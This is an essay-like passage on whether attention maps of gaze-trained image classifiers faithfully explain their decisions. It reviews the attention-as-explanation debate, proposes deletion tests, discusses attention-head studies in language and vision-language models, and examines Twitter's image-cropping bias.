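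Researchers still often treat similarity to people as a mark of a good explanation. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking data as the ground truth for classifiers' attention maps of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They kept the gaze data out of training, so the comparison is a sound measure of how human-like each map is. But a classifier might recognise a disease from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray. A map that exposed this fault would score badly, because radiologists don't look there for signs of disease, while a map that hid it by showing the lungs would score well.

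### The argument, premise by premise

Knights's case for interpretability rests on four premises:

1. Psychologists can explain human gaze with well-tested concepts, such as a priority for living things.
2. After training, the model's attention map shows the same tendencies as human gaze.
3. The concepts that explain these tendencies in people also explain them in the model.
4. The attention map reflects what drives the model's output.

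If all four hold, psychology helps to explain the model's answers.

The first premise is reasonable, although the explanation for people's interest in animals is less settled than Knights suggests. The second is true, but the changes were small. The third is only partly true. People may watch animals because their ancestors needed to, whereas the tuned model attends more to animals because its training loss rewarded matching gaze maps. This difference matters for explaining why the model attends to animals, but not for predicting the next map.

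The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, but Knights offers no direct evidence for it. Knights suggests that measuring cognitive biases addresses common concerns about attention maps, citing work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They were concerned that some methods produce the same map even after researchers replace the model's parameters with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a method explains nothing about the model.

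Attention rollout would fail one version of this check. Randomising the ViT's final classification layer would make the model's answers meaningless but leave the rollout map unchanged, because rollout uses only the attention weights of the earlier layers. The map could still correctly show which patches feed the CLS token.

### Two readings of unchanged accuracy

The loss moved the attention map towards the human one while holding the CLS vector, from which the model computes its answer, close to its original value. There are two ways in which a model could satisfy both demands:

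- **Rerouting:** the tuned model draws on different patches and still reaches the same answers, because the photograph contains enough evidence in several places.
- **Detachment:** the tuned model draws on the same patches as before, and only the map has changed.

An invented example with two patches, a dog's head and its body, shows how both could work. The model multiplies each patch's value by its attention weight and adds the results. Training raises the head's weight from 0.25 to 0.50 and lowers the body's from 0.75 to 0.50.

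| | Values before (head, body) | Values after | Contributions before | Contributions after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1.25, 3.75 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 before and after |
| Detachment | 8, 4 | 4, 6 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 before and after |

The map changes in the same way in both cases, and the output stays at 5. The head's contribution doubles under rerouting but stays the same under detachment, where a fall in its value offsets the rise in its weight.

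A real ViT can't adjust each patch's value separately, because it computes all the values in a layer with the same parameters. But training could still partly compensate for a change in attention by changing what the patches pass on. Training could also have put the human-like pattern mostly into heads that have little effect on the answer, and rollout would still show it because it averages all the heads in a layer equally.

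Both readings may well be partly right. The map changed so little that accuracy might have barely changed even if the map were completely faithful, so Knights's parity result is consistent with both.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that produces different maps for two models with the same predictions is unfaithful, so rollout would fail. But the assumption rules out rerouting by definition, and rerouting is one of the possibilities to be tested. Knights also showed only that the two models have the same accuracy, not that they make the same predictions.

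A model's strategy can also change while its rollout map stays much the same. This seems to have happened in the ViT that Fel and colleagues trained.

### The debate about attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers who work on text debated whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from those of a trained model but gave almost the same output, and they often found them. They reasoned that if attention explained the output, moving it to very different words should have changed the output.

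Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the original one false. They then trained complete models to do what Jain and Wallace had done by hand, using the loss

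$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}},\, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{old}})$$

Here *ŷ* is a model's predicted probabilities and *α* is its attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Much like Knights's loss, this one has a term that discourages changes to the output and a term that moves the attention, but it moves the attention away from the old weights instead of towards a human map.

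It worked on several datasets. On film reviews, the new model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The average distance between their attention weights was 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. A model can therefore learn very different attention weights and classify just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the new attention still marked informative words. They gave the weights to a much simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the new ones. This suggests that the new weights had lost most of the information in the original weights about which words mattered.

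The same test on the ViT would be hard to interpret. Human gaze tends to fall on the main subject of a photograph, so the new map could help a simple classifier even if the tuned ViT made no use of it. Another of their checks, freezing the attention weights at uniform values, would transfer better. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The ViT's rollout maps are already nearly uniform, so it would be useful to measure how much accuracy it loses when the CLS token has to weight all patches equally.

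Later papers narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that when attention changes a great deal, researchers can't tell whether the new attention is an alternative explanation or a misleading one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Changing attention without changing the output therefore seems to be easier on some tasks than on others. It was easy when the output was a single yes-or-no probability, but Knights held 768 numbers fixed, which probably leaves less room for attention to change.

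There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls this an open problem because researchers rely on different indirect measures, whose results vary between tasks and models. Many researchers accept that faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, and that a useful test must be able to prove an explanation wrong. Running such a test means changing something, using the explanation to predict the effect, and checking the prediction.

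### Tests that would separate rerouting from detachment

The easiest test uses results that Knights already has. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each is wrong on 10,000. They could be wrong on the same photographs or on completely different ones, and their average accuracy would be the same. The Bayes factor doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it depends on the average difference between the models, and gains on some images cancel losses on others.

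Researchers could measure the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities for each photograph and check whether the answers changed most for the photographs whose maps changed most. Rerouting should produce this relationship unless the evidence is highly redundant. Under detachment, the two models should give nearly identical answers throughout, including the same wrong labels. A clear relationship would therefore be evidence of rerouting, but its absence would not establish detachment.

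Deleting patches tests the map more directly. Researchers remove the patches with the highest weights and record how far the probability of the model's original answer falls, or keep only those patches and see how much of the probability remains:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{whole image}) - p(\text{without top } k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{whole image}) - p(\text{only top } k)$$

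If the map is faithful, the first number should be large and the second small. The calculation uses the label the model chose, correct or not, because an explanation should also cover the model's mistakes.

Both models need testing with both maps. The tuned model's new map resembles human gaze, and removing whatever people look at may harm any classifier, so deleting patches from the tuned model in the order of that map is not enough. The invented figures below show the fall in probability, in percentage points, after deleting the top 20 patches.

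| Order of deletion | Original model (rerouting) | Tuned model (rerouting) | Original model (detachment) | Tuned model (detachment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old map | 30 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| New map | 28 | 34 | 35 | 35 |

Under detachment, the new map predicts the tuned model's behaviour better than the old map does (35 against 30), but it predicts the original model's behaviour equally well. Training has therefore not changed which patches matter, and the higher score is not evidence that gaze training worked. Under rerouting, the new map's advantage over the old one is 8 points on the tuned model and −2 on the original. The number to report is the difference between the advantages on the two models, which is 10 points under rerouting and zero under detachment.

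The two maps are so similar that their top 20 patches would overlap heavily. A more sensitive version of the test would delete the patches that gained the most weight in training and, separately, those that lost the most. If the rerouting account is right, the patches that gained weight should matter more to the tuned model than to the original, and those that lost weight should matter less.

The method of deletion also matters. A grey square adds an unfamiliar object to the image, and a dog-shaped hole may still look like a dog. Deletion is cleaner in a ViT, where researchers can leave a patch's vector out of the sequence. Running the test with and without filler would show whether the result depends on the filler.

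Masking whole objects would help test whether the size and animacy biases affect the model's decisions. Researchers could hide an animal in a COCO photograph, then an inanimate object of the same size at the same distance from the centre, and measure how far the model's probabilities shift each time. If the stronger animacy preference affects decisions, the extra shift caused by hiding the animal should be greater in the tuned model than in the original. This test doesn't need correct labels, so it would work even though COCO's categories differ from ImageNet's. Researchers could compare small and large objects in the same way. Most of COCO's small objects are smaller than a patch, however, so they would have to be masked in the photograph itself.

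### Human-like attention that does little work

Nobody appears to have published these tests for a gaze-trained classifier. The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which people saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. They had recordings of the participants' eye movements and brain activity, and they gave text versions of the puzzles to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

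Pinier and colleagues started from the heads whose outputs best matched the brain recordings and found a group that attended to the odd one out, such as the single B. They called these novelty heads and found similar ones in every model. The attention of the most typical novelty heads correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37.

They then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, where guessing among the four answers would give 25 per cent.

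| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 800 most novelty-like heads | 63.5% |
| 800 random heads | below 50% |
| 800 heads with the largest measured effect on the answer | 0% |

Each removal took out about 16 per cent of the model's 5,120 heads. Removing the heads that attended where people looked did less damage than removing heads at random, and this held on average across the 17 models. Another group of heads, which attended to repeated symbols, contributed more to the answers, although its attention correlated negatively with human gaze in every model.

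In five of the eight puzzle patterns, the odd symbol was also the correct answer, and most of the agreement with gaze came from those five. The heads that mattered most for the answer also attended to that symbol. Where a head attended therefore did not show whether the model was using that head. Removing a head can also understate its importance if other heads do the same job.

This setting is very different from image classification. The models read short rows of words or symbols and had not been trained on gaze, and the comparison covered selected heads rather than a map of the whole network. It still shows that attention can be human-like and have little influence on the output. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when its output hardly matters. Rollout counts such a head as much as any other in its layer.

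### Heads that steer a description

Another experiment found attention that clearly did affect the output. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) used six-panel comic strips to study Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They asked about each panel in turn and scored all 1,152 heads in the model's language part by how much attention each gave to that panel. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads". Despite the name, they did not compare these heads with human eye movements.

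They then forced these heads to attend to one chosen panel while the model answered a question about the whole strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, against 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Forcing 100 other heads to attend to the panel had no such effect, and forcing all the heads to do so produced nonsense.

The method also worked on COCO photographs, where the target was an object's bounding box:

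| Size of object | Answer named the target (gaze heads) | Answer named the target (other heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small (at least 27×27 pixels) | 61.7% | 18.6% |

Gandikota and Bau attribute the weaker result for small objects to how few image patches those objects cover. Some other models had no comparable heads. In Bunny-3B, for example, the best result was 8.3 per cent. The models without such heads were all trained with the image encoder fixed while the language part learned to use it. This may be why they lack them, but no controlled comparison has confirmed it yet.

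A November follow-up, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), showed how much the gaze heads do not explain. The researchers gave the same model strips in which each panel contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. They then copied internal values from one run of the model into another and observed how the answer changed.

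The model selects a location before the gaze heads act. A group of 16 "binding heads" matches the word "star" to the right panel, and 16 "relay heads" carry that location to the point where the model produces its answer. The gaze heads then fetch the contents of the panel, and when the answer is a word, later parts of the network express it in the language of the question. A map of the gaze heads' attention would show the selected location but not how the model selected it.

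Gandikota and colleagues also chose gaze heads by their effect on the answer instead of by where they attended, and this worked better. Copying the search instructions (the queries) of just 32 such heads from another run moved the answer to that run's panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the 100 original gaze heads. The two sets shared 23 heads, so where a head attended was still a good clue to whether it mattered.

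With the 32 heads blocked from the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2 per cent of the time, because it had also read the letter at an earlier point in the text. With both routes blocked, only 2.6 per cent of the answers were still right. Blocking one set of heads can make a place in the image seem unimportant when the model is getting the same information another way. Deleting the patch closes every route, so it is the better test of whether a place matters, though blocking heads is better for finding which route the model uses.

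Researchers selected the novelty heads because they matched a fixed pattern, and the gaze heads because their attention changed when the question changed. A head's response to the task may be a better sign that the model uses it than its resemblance to people, although two experiments on such different models can only suggest this. An ordinary classifier always has the same task, so researchers can't select its heads by changing the question. They would have to rank the heads by their effect on the answer.

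Another approach is to build a classifier whose decisions depend more directly on where it attends. EVA (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) classifies an image from a few glimpses, each with a sharp centre and a coarser surround. It is trained on labels alone, yet its sequence of glimpses resembles human gaze. It gets fine detail only from the places it glimpses, so the record of those glimpses is more closely tied to its decisions than a rollout map is. However, the record doesn't show which features of a glimpse mattered, and Pan and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness.

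### Using the three measures now

Until someone runs the causal tests, the measures of size, animacy and entropy are still useful for describing a model's attention map. They can show that a ViT gives animals slightly more attention per pixel than objects, but not that it relies on animals.

These bias measures can also be used to compare versions of a model, for example before and after an update. A shift in one of the biases shows that something inside the network has changed, even if accuracy has not. However, some variation between training runs is normal. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same text classifier eight times from different random starting points, and on one medical dataset the attention weights for one of the two classes differed considerably between runs. A comparison of two versions should therefore start by measuring how much the biases vary between repeated training runs.

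The third use is choosing which images to examine closely. Deleting each of the 196 patches in turn for SALICON's 5,000 validation images would take 980,000 runs per model, and deleting every pair of patches would take almost 100 times as many. Researchers could start with the images on which a bias is extreme or has changed the most. They should also include a random sample, because if a map misses the hospital stamp, they can't use it to find the X-rays where the model's answer depends on the stamp.

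### When a human-like bias is unwanted

People look at images in ways that suit their own purposes, which may differ from the classifier's task. A model that checks street scenes for damaged road signs gains little from attending more to pedestrians. A model that recognises a type of landscape or diffuse lung disease needs evidence from much of the image, so concentrating on a few places could make it perform worse. Even a preference for small objects is unhelpful when those objects are irrelevant to the task.

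The harm from such a bias depends on which reading is correct. Under rerouting, the model may neglect the decisive evidence. Under detachment, its answers are unaffected, but the attention map may reassure a person who checks it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case.

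The best-documented example of harm from a system trained on human gaze comes from Twitter, which cropped image previews around the point where a model predicted people were most likely to look. The model had learned from three public datasets, including SALICON. In 2020, users complained that it favoured people with lighter skin and cropped to women's bodies. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked for Twitter, investigated the complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They placed portraits of two celebrities side by side, 10,000 times for each pairing of groups, and recorded which person the model chose.

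The model favoured women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time. A smaller check did not support the complaint about women's bodies. At most 3 of 100 crops for each gender missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt.

This system chose its crop directly from the map, with no later step that could remove a bias. Because it cropped around the single highest point, it also turned slight differences in the map into all-or-nothing choices. A classifier that gives one face slightly more attention than another need not show such a large effect.

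It is less clear that the model inherited its preferences from people. When Yee and colleagues scored each portrait separately instead of side by side, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white people reversed among men. They suggest that the model may respond to contrast, such as light skin against the dark backgrounds common in these portraits, though they call this speculative.

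Sarch and colleagues' model is a clearer case of inheritance, since its tendency to look back came from human fixations. To test for inheritance in Twitter's model, researchers would need to record where people look when shown the same pairs of portraits, and check whether they look more at the same faces.
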